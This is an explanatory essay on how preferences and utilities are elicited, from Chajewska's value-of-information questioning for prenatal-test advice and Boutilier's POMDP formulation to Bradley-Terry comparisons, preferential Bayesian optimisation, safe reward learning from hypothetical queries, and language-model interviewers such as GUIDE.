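Wang and Boutilier choose questions that reduce regret without needing probabilities for the patient's possible utilities. But a hospital that has interviewed earlier patients has some idea of what the next one will say. In 2000, Chajewska and colleagues published an algorithm that uses records of those interviews to choose each question and decide when to stop.

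Each question is a standard gamble with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether u, the utility of partial recovery, is above 0.7. As Boutilier (2014) notes in *2534 Lecture 3*, these questions are easier to answer than a request for an exact number, but each answer only narrows the possible range of u.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from a prior over the utilities the new patient might have. Many medical centres collect utilities from patients to compare the costs and benefits of treatments, and Chajewska and colleagues estimate the prior from such a collection. If the population contains distinct groups, such as violinists and retired people, the prior can combine several bell curves. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

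1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the mean utility of each outcome. A strategy is a complete plan, such as "take the test, and operate only if it is positive".
2. It estimates how much utility the patient should expect to lose if she follows this strategy without answering any more questions. If the expected loss is below a limit set in advance, the algorithm recommends the strategy and stops.
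3. Otherwise, it calculates the value of information of the possible questions and asks the one with the highest value.
4. It updates the distribution on the answer and returns to the first step.

Suppose earlier patients' answers were spread so evenly that every u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Surgery is then the best treatment for now, and the expected loss from stopping is:

expected loss = average over u of [EU(best treatment for u) − EU(recommended treatment)]

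This comes to 0.045, the value to the patient of learning u before choosing. In larger problems, the program samples many utility functions from the distribution, finds the best strategy for each and averages the losses.

If 0.045 is too much, the algorithm looks for a question. The value of a question is the expected improvement in the decision:

value = P(yes) × [highest EU after yes] + P(no) × [highest EU after no] − [highest EU now]

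Asking whether u is above 0.7 settles which treatment is better, so the question is worth the full 0.045, and no question could be worth more. The expected loss is 0 after either answer, so the algorithm stops.

The prior can also make every question worthless. If all the earlier patients had u between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected loss would be 0, and the algorithm would recommend surgery without asking anything. A new patient with u = 0.9 would lose 0.2, and nobody would notice. The expected loss is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the new patient resembles the earlier ones.

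### Value of information is not information gain

As a first question, asking whether u is above 0.5 is worth only 0.025, even though it halves the range of u and provides more information than asking whether u is above 0.7. After a yes, the mean of u is 0.75, so the patient takes the drug and expects to gain 0.05 over surgery. After a no, she has the surgery she would have had anyway. If she answers correctly, the expected information about u is the entropy of her answer. This is 1 bit for the question about 0.5, the most any yes-or-no question can provide, and 0.88 bits for the question about 0.7.

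| Is u above... | Information about u (bits) | Information about which treatment is better (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.025 |

The question about 0.3 is worthless, although it provides the same amount of information about u as the question about 0.7. Even a yes raises the mean only to 0.65, so surgery remains the better choice. The question about 0.9 provides less than half as much information as the question about 0.5 but is worth the same.

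Like halving the range, choosing questions by information gain suits researchers with no particular decision in mind. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues choose each question to get as much information as possible about how a person treats risk and delay.

An adviser can also measure information about the decision instead of about u. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) describes roughly this method. It starts with a database of complete utility functions and sorts them into clusters, so that one strategy is good for everyone in a cluster. The distance between two people's utility functions is the average of what each would lose by following the other's best strategy. Comparing the numbers directly would give too much weight to outcomes that rarely happen. The program then builds a tree of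 yes-or-no questions that assigns each new person to a cluster. At every branch, it picks the question that provides the most information about which cluster the person belongs to.

In the treatment example, the clusters would be the patients for whom surgery is better and those for whom the drug is better. The third column of the table shows that the first question under this method would also be about 0.7. But the method doesn't account for how much is at stake. The questions about 0.3 and 0.9 provide the same information about which treatment is better, but only the question about 0.9 can improve the decision. Patients who answer yes to it would lose at least 0.2 by having the surgery, while those who answer no to the question about 0.3 were going to have the right treatment anyway.

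### Why the best threshold is where two strategies tie

There are infinitely many thresholds to ask about, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs to check only a few. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, we can hold every utility except u at its mean. Each strategy's expected utility is then a straight line when plotted against u. The line for surgery is flat at 0.7, and the line for the drug rises from 0 to 1. They cross at u = 0.7, where the two treatments have equal expected utility.

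If the doctor asks about 0.5, everyone who answers yes gets the drug. Patients whose u is between 0.5 and 0.7 would have done better with surgery, by 0.1 on average. They make up 20% of all patients, so raising the threshold to the tie adds 0.02, which is the difference between 0.025 and 0.045.

The same argument works for any two strategies an adviser would recommend after the two answers. If the threshold isn't at the point where the two strategies are equally good, some people get the worse one, and moving the threshold to that point corrects this. The move also changes the mean utility after each answer, so a third strategy may be better still, but that can only make the question more valuable.

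The mean of u after a yes and the mean after a no both rise as the threshold rises, so once a strategy stops being the best response to an answer, it can't become the best again at a higher threshold. If m strategies are best for some value of u, the algorithm therefore has to check at most 2m − 1 thresholds for each outcome, instead of one for every possible tie between two strategies, a number that grows with m². Chajewska and colleagues also prove that m can't exceed the number of points in the decision tree. In a large problem, this makes m far smaller than the number of possible strategies, which grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

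In practice, utilities are often correlated. A woman who would find it very hard to have a child with Down's syndrome after one test would probably find it hard after another. If the prior is a joint bell curve, the means of the other utilities change linearly with u, and the proof still holds. But an answer such as "u is above 0.7" cuts off part of the curve, and what remains no longer has this property. The algorithm therefore uses the closest complete bell curve to select a question. It still uses the exact distribution to determine when to stop, so the approximation may lead to a poor question but doesn't distort the estimate of the expected loss.

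### Advice about prenatal tests

Chajewska and colleagues tested the algorithm on a decision about prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for Down's syndrome and similar conditions, or neither, and then decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests can cause a miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling is more accurate than amniocentesis and can be done earlier, but it is more likely to cause a miscarriage. The model has 108 outcomes, of which more than 70 can occur in practice, and a conventional interview would need a series of standard gambles for each of those.

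The researchers had utility functions from 51 pregnant women who were considering the tests. They estimated the prior from four fifths of the women, tried the algorithm on the rest, and repeated this until they had tried it on all 51. They did this for every age of the mother, because the probability of Down's syndrome rises with age. With so few women, they had to assume that utilities don't depend on age and that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. The table gives the results for two limits on the expected loss, with ranges that cover the different ages.

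| | Looser limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The algorithm usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask more questions than necessary. Chajewska and colleagues report that it asked far fewer questions than the 1998 clustering method in the same domain, with a similar loss under the looser limit and a much smaller one under the tighter limit.

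A few questions are enough partly because most differences between women don't affect the advice. Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues had found this in a smaller version of the model, with 22 outcomes and 18 sensible strategies. Only four strategies were best for any of the 55 women in their database, at any of the ages they considered. In the two question trees they show, a 45-year-old answers at most five questions and a teenager at most six. For teenagers, the most important question was how bad it would be to have a child with Down's syndrome without having had a test. The condition is so rare in teenage pregnancies that only an extreme answer justifies testing. For 45-year-olds, the advice depended more on their attitudes to miscarriage and abortion.

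Whether the remaining loss is small depends on which outcomes define the scale. A loss of 0.01 is as bad as replacing a 1% chance of the best outcome with a 1% chance of the worst. In the 1998 paper, the worst outcome was the woman's death. If the same scale applies to the later experiment, then by the women's own utilities the average loss of 0.04 is as bad as a 4% risk of death, and the largest loss is as bad as a 28% risk. In that case, the tighter limit seems well worth the extra three to five questions.

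These tests were also easier than a real interview. The program took the answers from utilities the women had already provided, so no answer could contradict those utilities. The 51 women had also helped to define what a typical new patient looks like. Boutilier raises this concern about the clustering method when he asks how different the utility functions outside the database could be. He also points out that the method made larger errors for 45-year-olds, for whom small changes in utility often change the best strategy.

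### When one question is never enough

The algorithm values each question as if it were the last. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that a question's full value also depends on the questions that could follow, but consider that value impossible to calculate in practice. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) gives an example where this shortcut fails.

Imagine six dishes arranged in a circle. The adviser knows that a diner loves two neighbouring dishes, with a utility of about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, with a utility of about 0.05 each. Every neighbouring pair is equally likely to be the one she loves. For each pair, there is a restaurant that serves one of the two dishes at random. A seventh restaurant always serves a safe dish worth about 0.75. (Boutilier's example has abstract outcomes instead of dishes.)

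The restaurant for the diner's favourite pair is worth 0.95 to her, but one chosen blindly is worth only 0.35, so the adviser should start with the safe dish, which is worth 0.75. Suppose he asks whether she loves the second dish and she says yes. Her other favourite could be the first or the third, so his best gamble is worth (0.95 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.725, which is less than the safe dish. If she says no, the gambles look even worse. No single answer can change the recommendation, so every question has a value of 0.

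A second question could, however, identify the pair and raise the diner's expected utility to 0.95. The adviser needs about 2.7 well-chosen questions on average to find the pair. In Boutilier's version, each question lowers her utility by 0.02, so the total reduction is about 0.05, compared with a gain of 0.2 if her answers are correct. An adviser who looks only one question ahead asks nothing and recommends the safe dish. Under Chajewska and colleagues' stopping rule, the program would continue because the expected loss is 0.2, but it would have no reason to prefer one question to another.

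Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a model of someone who makes a series of choices without being able to see the true state of the world. Here the hidden state is the patient's utility function, which doesn't change during the interview. At each step, the adviser can ask a question, which costs something and provides evidence about the hidden state, or recommend a treatment, which ends the interview. The value of the adviser's current beliefs is the larger of two quantities:

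value of deciding = highest EU of any treatment now

value of asking = highest, over all questions, of [sum over answers of P(answer) × value of the updated beliefs − cost of the question]

The value of the updated beliefs already includes the value of any further questions, so an early question can be worth asking because of the later questions it leads to. Boutilier also gives slightly less weight to later steps. The same rule determines when to stop asking. In the treatment example, the doctor should ask about 0.7 if the question costs less than 0.045, and otherwise recommend surgery immediately. The cost can include the time a question takes and how hard it is to think about. Similarly, Chajewska and colleagues suggest giving a second question about the same outcome a lower cost than a question about a new one.

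The formulation also allows for wrong answers. Chajewska and colleagues' algorithm rules out every utility that contradicts an answer, while Boutilier gives each type of question a fixed probability of a wrong yes and a wrong no. Suppose the patient answers the question about 0.7 incorrectly 20% of the time, whatever her u is. If she says yes, the probability that her u really is above 0.7 is:

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

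The mean of u is then about 0.67, so the doctor should still recommend surgery, and a single answer again has no value. But if the doctor asks twice and the patient's errors are independent, two yes answers raise the mean to 0.79 and make the drug the better choice. Asking twice is then worth 0.019.

Such a problem can't in general be solved exactly because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier therefore had a computer approximate the values in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this took more than three hours on a computer of the time, but choosing a question during the interview took a few hundredths of a second. He calls the results preliminary. The program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was too rough, and in the example with seven outcomes it sometimes kept asking after it had enough information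 to choose a decision. Looking one question ahead may be good enough for problems like prenatal testing, where it already leaves only a small average loss.

Boutilier mentions that a shop could use the same mathematics to choose questions that increase its own profit, by learning what a customer is likely to buy. The value of a question would then be its value to the shop, and the customer would have a reason to hide her preferences.

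### How much wrong answers matter

Assuming the same error rate for everyone is convenient, but it may exaggerate the harm errors do. If 10% of patients answer the question about 0.7 incorrectly regardless of their u, its value falls from 0.045 to 0.016. If the error rate is above about 15.5%, the question is worthless on its own. But Chajewska and colleagues expect most mistakes to occur when the two options are almost equally good. Suppose patients with a u between 0.6 and 0.8 answer at random and everyone else answers correctly. Then 10% of all patients still answer incorrectly, but the question is worth 0.040 because those patients lose little by getting the wrong treatment.

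Both of their methods tend to avoid difficult questions. The clustering method tends to select thresholds that fall in gaps between the utilities in its database. In the experiment with the later algorithm, the threshold differed from the woman's utility by an average of 0.41 in the first question, 0.21 in the second, and 0.13 in the third. The questions therefore get harder as the interview continues, but they remain easier than the last questions in a conventional standard gamble.

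### Answers that depend on the order of the questions

Besides random mistakes, the method a conventional interviewer uses to find the patient's utility may also affect the result. Titration changes the chance of a cure in small steps until her answer changes. The "ping-pong" method jumps between high and low chances, for example from 100% to 10% and then to 90%. If the patient has a settled utility function, both methods should give the same number.

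Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998), in *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, tested this in a randomised trial. Healthy volunteers valued health states related to Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder, using one of two computer programs that differed only in the search method. The mean utility of the same health state differed by as much as 0.28, depending on the search method and the type of question. The effect of the search method persisted when the volunteers repeated the task in the second and third weeks, and their answers didn't converge on a single value. Lenert and colleagues conclude that utilities are "heavily influenced by, if not created during, the process of elicitation".

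*Time trade-off*, a review of a method that asks how many years of life people would give up to be healthy, reports that titration produces values 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong. It also describes a study in which the value used in the first question influenced the final answer. Boutilier describes a similar anchoring effect in an experiment where business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security number before bidding for wine and chocolate. Those with a number above 50 bid 60% to 120% more than those with a lower number.

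Some people don't understand the task. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, a study of patients with melanoma, cites an earlier attempt to send a standard gamble by post, which failed because many patients had trouble understanding it. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* used titration because people had reported difficulties with the ping-pong method. Its website also prevents illogical answers, such as accepting a gamble and then rejecting it when the chance of a cure is higher. This makes the data consistent but hides how often people would have contradicted themselves, which an adviser would need to know to estimate an error rate.

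A shift in the answers can lower the value of a question. Suppose every patient answers as if her u were 0.15 higher than it is. The question about 0.7 then separates patients at a true u of 0.55, and those between 0.55 and 0.7 take the drug when they should have had surgery. This lowers the average benefit of asking from 0.045 to 0.034. With a shift of 0.28, the benefit is only 0.006. A doctor who used titration could thus recommend the drug to a patient near the threshold when a doctor who used ping-pong would recommend surgery.

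As with distorted probabilities, repeating the question doesn't correct such a shift, because the errors are no longer independent. The adviser could measure the shift only by asking the question in more than one way.

Another difficulty is that the algorithm's prior comes from earlier patients' utilities. If the hospital collected these by titration, they may be higher than the same patients would have reported in another kind of interview. The algorithm can switch to a different outcome after every answer, so it follows neither standard order, and the new patient's answers may be on a slightly different scale from the prior. The prior also determines the first question, which may influence the patient's later answers.

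Changing the type of question can remove some biases. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, propose the tradeoff method, which works even if people don't weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Suppose a patient values an even chance of living 12 or 5 years as much as an even chance of living 10 or 6 years. Suppose she also values an even chance of 15 or 5 years as much as an even chance of 12 or 6 years. Then going from 10 to 12 years must be worth as much to her as going from 12 to 15, because each gain exactly makes up for having 5 years instead of 6 in the other half of the gamble. Any distortion in how she weighs an even chance is the same in both comparisons, so it cancels out.

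The tradeoff method usually needs a few more questions than the standard gamble, and its gambles are more complicated. Because it needs outcomes that the interviewer can vary in small steps, such as years of life or amounts of money, a doctor couldn't apply it directly to the three outcomes in the treatment example. It also doesn't solve the problem of a patient who forms her preferences during the interview. She has no existing utility function for the questions to reveal, so there is no true u with which to calculate her loss. A doctor could still interview her in two different orders. If both lead to the same treatment, the doctor doesn't have to choose between the two sets of utilities. If they lead to different treatments, her preferences aren't settled enough for the doctor to choose a treatment by calculation.

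## How are preferences learned from comparisons and from ordinary language?

Many people find standard gambles hard but can usually say more easily which of two things they would rather have. They don't always choose the same way, though. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee will sometimes order coffee, while someone who hates coffee hardly ever will. If people are least consistent when two options are nearly equal, we can use how often they switch to estimate how far apart the options are in value. Pareto, by contrast, thought such choices could reveal only an order of preference.

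### From a choice to a posterior

Economists express this idea as a random utility model. On any occasion, the utility of an option is the sum of a fixed part and a random part, and the person picks the option with the higher total. The random part covers passing moods, oversights and anything else the observer can't see. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard version, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the fixed parts:

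P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)) / T))

Here T measures how random the choices are. If the two utilities are equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A's utility is higher by T, she chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3T, 95% of the time. *Human–AI collaboration*, a study of which AI agents people prefer to work with, writes the same model in terms of odds. With T at 1, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the difference in utility.

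We can use the formula to update beliefs about a patient. Suppose her utility for partial recovery, u, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.4, and she says she prefers the drug to surgery. The drug is worth u to her, and surgery is worth 0.7. If T is 0.1, she would give this answer with probability 0.88 if u were 0.9, and with probability 0.05 if u were 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that u is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If T were 0.5, her answer would be much weaker evidence, and the probability would rise only to 0.63.

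Boutilier's interviews used a fixed error rate for each type of question. In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes are most common when the options are almost equally good, as Chajewska and colleagues also expected.

Choices alone can't separate the utilities from T. A patient who picks the drug 88% of the time could have a utility difference of 0.2 and a T of 0.1, or a difference of 0.4 and a T of 0.2. If she picks the drug every time, a larger difference always fits slightly better, so the data show only the order, as Pareto said. The estimated size of a preference therefore comes entirely from people's inconsistency, and it need not match the size that a standard gamble would measure. A patient may answer inconsistently about two complicated treatments because they are hard to compare, even if one would be much better for her.

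### Options that nobody has compared

A painkiller can come in any dose, so a doctor can't ask a patient to compare every pair of doses. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over utility functions, extends the patient's answers to the remaining doses. It gives the utilities of any finite list of options a joint normal distribution in which similar options have strongly correlated utilities.

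Suppose that before any questions, the utility of each dose has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The utilities of 20 and 25 milligrams have a correlation of 0.95, those of 25 and 40 milligrams 0.6, and those of 20 and 40 milligrams 0.4. The patient correctly reports that she prefers 20 milligrams to 40. The mean utility of 20 milligrams rises to 0.44, and that of 40 milligrams falls to −0.44. The mean for 25 milligrams also rises, to 0.25, although nobody asked her about that dose.

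This inference is reliable only if the correlations are accurate. If the patient becomes too drowsy to play the violin at 22 milligrams, then 20 and 25 milligrams are very different for her, and her answer about one dose is a misleading guide to the other. A few comparisons near 22 milligrams would correct the mistake, but only if the doctor thought to ask for them.

After a comparison, the exact distribution is no longer a bell curve, because the answer makes some combinations of utilities much less likely than others. In *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) approximate this distribution with a bell curve centred on its peak, as Chu and Ghahramani suggested in 2005. Lin and colleagues also assume that the random part of utility follows a bell curve, which gives a formula slightly different from Bradley-Terry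 but with much the same shape.

### Searching by comparisons alone

Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses a model like this to find the best option without asking the person for numerical ratings. It fits the model to the answers so far, picks the next pair for the person to compare, and repeats. *DT-PBO* (2025) contrasts it with duelling bandits, a related method that in its classical form compares a fixed list of options and estimates how often each one wins. Preferential Bayesian optimisation models the utilities behind the wins, usually with a Gaussian process, so it can recommend an option the person has never compared.

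Learning from comparisons is useful when experts can recognise a good result but can't write a formula for it. *Beyond Scalar Objectives* applies a pairwise Gaussian process to automated laboratory experiments, whose results may be images or spectra. A scientist judging them may have to consider performance, stability and cost together. Scoring each result would require deciding in advance how much each of these factors counts, but the scientist can often just say which of two results is better.

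One way to choose the next pair to compare is the knowledge gradient, another name for the value of information. Calculating it requires the updated probabilities after each possible answer, and these don't follow a bell curve. Researchers had considered the exact calculation intractable until Wu and Gardner (2026) derived a formula for it in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*. The exact version often outperformed existing methods on their benchmark problems, though they also present a case where the knowledge gradient works poorly.

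### Separate models of outcomes and utilities

The usual method learns directly how much a person likes each design, such as a car body or a web page. Lin and colleagues point out that this wastes time when designs have several outcomes and each design is slow to test, because the person has to wait for new test results before she can make new comparisons.

They therefore use two Gaussian processes. One predicts a design's outcomes from the tests so far, and the other estimates the person's utility for any combination of outcomes. Between tests, the program can ask her about hypothetical outcomes, such as whether she would accept a heavier car in exchange for a safer one. The two models are divided in the same way as the table of treatment results and the patient's u.

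To choose questions, the program looks for the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

EUBO(A, B) = average of max(U(A), U(B)) over the posterior

If u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, comparing surgery with the drug has an EUBO of 0.745. Surgery alone is worth 0.7, so the question is worth 0.045, the same as learning whether u is above 0.7. Comparing the drug with no recovery has an EUBO of only 0.5, because the answer is obvious.

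Lin and colleagues prove that if people answer without error, a pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest value of information. If, after one of the answers, the program would recommend a third option instead of the one the person chose, it could have put that option in the question. The best question is therefore a choice between two options the program might recommend.

When people make errors, the pair with the highest EUBO is worth at most 0.43λ less than the best question would be with perfect answers, where λ measures the noise. This guarantee can be weak. In the treatment example, the best question is worth 0.045 with perfect answers. If λ is 0.1, the guaranteed value is only about 0.002, although the question would actually be worth about 0.035.

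The program also needs to avoid asking about outcomes that no design can produce. A person's opinion of a car that is both extremely light and extremely safe doesn't help them choose among real cars. Before each question, Lin and colleagues draw a random but plausible version of the outcome model and ask only about outcomes that would be possible if that version were true.

They tested this on simulated engineering problems, including one about vehicle safety with five design variables and three outcomes. Simulated choosers picked the worse option 10% of the time. After an initial round of tests, they answered 25 questions before each of three further rounds. In the main comparison, the EUBO methods found better designs than every method except one that was given the true utility function. Asking all 75 questions after the first round worked about as well, so a busy engineer could answer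 them in one sitting. The older method of comparing only tested designs did much worse when all the questions came early.

### Choosing from a whole curve

A single comparison provides at most one bit of information, while picking a favourite from 16 options can provide up to four. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) applies this to training private machine learning models. Differential privacy adds noise to the training so that outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. More noise gives more privacy and usually less accuracy. The program draws a hypothetical curve of possible trade-offs, and the person marks the point she likes best.

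The update works as before, with a formula that covers more than two options:

P(point) = exp(U(point) / T) / (sum of exp(U / T) over all points on the curve)

With two points, this is the Bradley-Terry model. In simulations with 30 runs each, the program learned about as much from randomly drawn curves as from pairs it had carefully chosen with the knowledge gradient. It learned the most from carefully chosen curves.

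Yang and colleagues claim that pairwise comparisons are mentally demanding, while *DT-PBO* describes them as easy to answer. The simulations can't show which is right, because simulated choosers never get tired or misread a graph. The simulations also favoured the program by drawing the choosers' true preferences from the same distribution that the program used as its prior.

The experiments show that a bad assumption about the form of the utility function can distort the advice. The curve of privacy against accuracy is S-shaped. If the program assumed that utility is a weighted sum of privacy and accuracy, it would recommend one end of the curve for nearly every choice of weights, even to people who want a compromise. Yang and colleagues instead divide each score by its weight and use the lower result as the utility. If both weights are 0.5, a design that scores 0.9 and 0.3 has a utility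 of 0.6, while one that scores 0.5 on both has a utility of 1. This form lets the program recommend compromises, but the researchers chose it before anyone answered a question.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

People can also judge what an agent does instead of comparing outcomes. However, a physical robot may break something before anyone can tell it not to. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) introduced ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), in which people judge behaviour that hasn't happened yet.

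The agent first learns a world model and uses it to generate hypothetical states. A person accepts or rejects each one, and the answers train several reward models. A test where the agent moved a simulated point mass used four. The person's answer is likely to be informative for states where the models' predictions differ. For example, if three models give a high reward to a robot driving across a wet floor and the fourth gives a low one, the agent can show the person this scene before it drives across a real wet floor.

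This removes the danger from learning what people want, but not from learning how the world works. According to *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), the original method learned its world model from random sampling in the environment. A robot that moves at random can knock things over before anyone has judged its behavior. If the training data includes no wet floors, the world model may also fail to predict a skid that would make a person reject the plan. The 2022 paper compared its own method with a modified ReQueST, and first trained the reward models on an expert's demonstration to give them a starting point.

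*Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to ask about hypothetical actions without learning a world model. The robot stops before acting, proposes two actions, and asks a person which is better. The person also says whether at least one is unsafe. If she prefers the first because the second is unsafe, the robot records the strongest possible preference, 1. If she prefers the first but both are safe, it records 0.75.

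A warning also makes the robot ask about other actions it could take from the same place. If moving left on a bridge is fatal, moving right may be too, and the robot should find out before it tries. It asks less often as it becomes familiar with a place. With a typical setting, the chance of asking is 0.9ⁿ after n earlier questions there, or about 35% after ten.

A method that asks people about hypothetical actions was significantly safer than earlier ways of learning safely from preferences in a simulated island world where the agent must avoid water. People with varied backgrounds also used it to train a real mobile robot in a few minutes. The questions about hypothetical actions made training safer and slightly shorter.

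This method relies on the person's predictions instead of a learned world model. She has to know that the robot would fall if it moved left, which is easy on a small grid but much harder for a helicopter. Kazantzidis and colleagues acknowledge that complex tasks would need expert trainers, and that a self-driving car can't always stop to ask. With ReQueST, the person only needs to recognise a bad result, but the world model has to predict it correctly.

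### Language models as interviewers

All these methods restrict people to answers that fit a formula. A patient who says "I could live with some pain, but I must be able to play" tells the doctor more than a choice between two treatments would. In 2023, Li, Tamkin and colleagues proposed GATE, a method in which a language model interviews people in ordinary language. But the model doesn't keep an explicit record of its uncertainty about the person's preferences.

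OPEN (2024) combines a language model with Bayesian updating. The language model lists features that might matter in a decision, such as an investment's fees. A statistical program then picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and the language model puts it into words. PEBOL (2024) asks yes-or-no questions about aspects of the options and keeps a separate probability distribution for each option's utility.

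Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, extend OPEN to more kinds of questions and to free text. They apply the system to investment portfolios, where the utility of a portfolio is a weighted sum of its scores on dimensions such as risk, income and fees. GUIDE keeps 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability. An interview has two phases:

1. In discovery, a language model finds out which dimensions matter to the investor. It can propose new ones, but the program accepts a dimension only if it corresponds to measured features of the portfolios and adds something new.
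2. In calibration, the program learns the weights. It can ask the investor to compare two portfolios, ask which of two dimensions matters more, or ask about strict rules such as "nothing above 40% risk".

GUIDE asks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about how the portfolios rank. Because it selects questions by information gain rather than value of information, it may ask one that only helps rank portfolios the investor would never buy. When she compares two portfolios, GUIDE updates each set of weights using the Bradley-Terry formula with T = 0.5.

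If the investor writes a sentence instead, the language model gives each dimension a positive or negative score based on what the sentence implies. The program uses these scores to change the probability of each set of weights by a limited amount. Suppose two sets are equally probable, one with a high weight on safety and one with a low weight, and she writes "I can't afford to lose this money". If the change multiplies the odds in favour of the high weight by 7, the probability of that set rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

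This number depends on the language model's reading of the sentence and on a limit set by the designers, whereas the corresponding number in the Bradley-Terry model follows from an explicit assumption about how people choose. Nobody has measured how often investors with a high weight on safety actually write such sentences. Tiwari and colleagues call the result a "quasi-likelihood", which seems right. The signs are also easy to get wrong. In their example, a dimension called "risk tolerance" gives higher scores to portfolios with less risk, so "I love volatility" should lower its weight.

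Before any interviews, GUIDE also learns rules from a survey of American investors, for example that older people tend to plan over shorter periods. A developer sees each rule as an English sentence and can edit or reject it. The program uses the remaining rules to adjust the probabilities when calibration begins.

### How well GUIDE found a portfolio

Tiwari and colleagues ran 50 simulations to test the systems on five investors, from an ambitious young one to a cautious retiree. Claude Sonnet 5 played each investor from a description and a hidden utility function. All the systems chose from the same 75 portfolios and could interact with an investor for 15 turns. The table gives the average regret, which is the utility lost compared with the best portfolio for that investor.

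| System | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.392 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, no survey or discovery | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| The same with the survey | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| The same with the survey and discovery | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.081 |

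By turn 5, the full system's regret was more than 90% below that of OPEN and PEBOL. Part of this gap may come from the language models, since GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 and the two older systems used GPT-5.4-mini. Tiwari and colleagues also had language models conduct interviews without any of GUIDE's other parts. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than these models did for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three.

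Tiwari and colleagues attribute GUIDE's good start to both the survey and discovery. But adding the survey alone made no difference to regret, which fell only when they added discovery too. The survey rules also don't affect the weights until discovery ends, which takes at least two turns, so they can hardly explain an advantage in the first turn. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the language model working out which dimensions mattered to each investor.

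The additional types of questions helped only briefly. After turn 5, the full system's regret more than doubled, while the comparisons-only version kept improving and ended with a third of the full system's regret. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that, late in an interview, a new type of question can look informative but disturb weights that are already accurate. In normal use, GUIDE stops when the ranking has settled, which may prevent some of this damage.

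### When assumptions replace answers

A language model given the sentence "I am a violinist" may predict that the patient would hate a partial recovery. Suppose it puts a probability of 0.95 on a u of 0.4 and 0.05 on a u of 0.9. The patient then says she would rather have the drug than surgery. With a T of 0.1, the probability that u is 0.9 rises to only 0.49 and the mean of u to 0.65, so the adviser still recommends surgery, against the only preference she has stated. If she gave the same answer again and her errors were independent, the mean would rise to 0.87 and the adviser would recommend the drug.

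This is a correct use of Bayes' rule. If records showed that only 5% of violinists had a u of 0.9, it would be reasonable to suspect that her first answer was a mistake. But a language model's 5% comes from its training and may not be based on any records. GUIDE's developers can inspect and change the survey rules, but they can't inspect in the same way why the language model interprets a sentence as it does.

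Simulated users are a poor test of this problem because they may share the interviewer's assumptions about what a retiree or a violinist wants. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulated users exaggerated their preferences, which made the preferences easier to infer. They also missed much of the detail and motivation behind real people's preferences. For example, real participants often revised a text just by cutting parts of it. GUIDE's simulated investors also had utility functions that were weighted sums of portfolio features, much as GUIDE assumes, so its regret would probably be higher with real investors.

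A better test would compare each simulated user with the person it imitates. *PRISM-X* (2026) sets up this comparison for conversations with AI models. A language model receives a real participant's demographics and description of their values, talks to the same four models that the participant did, and ranks them. In another condition, it ranks the models after reading the participant's conversations. This second task is easier, because what the participant wrote may already reveal what they liked.

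*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested a language model's assumptions on real people. It starts from the problem that two options may differ in thousands of ways, so a choice doesn't show which difference mattered. Someone who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes and doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. Nothing in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with many features makes one explanation more likely than the other.

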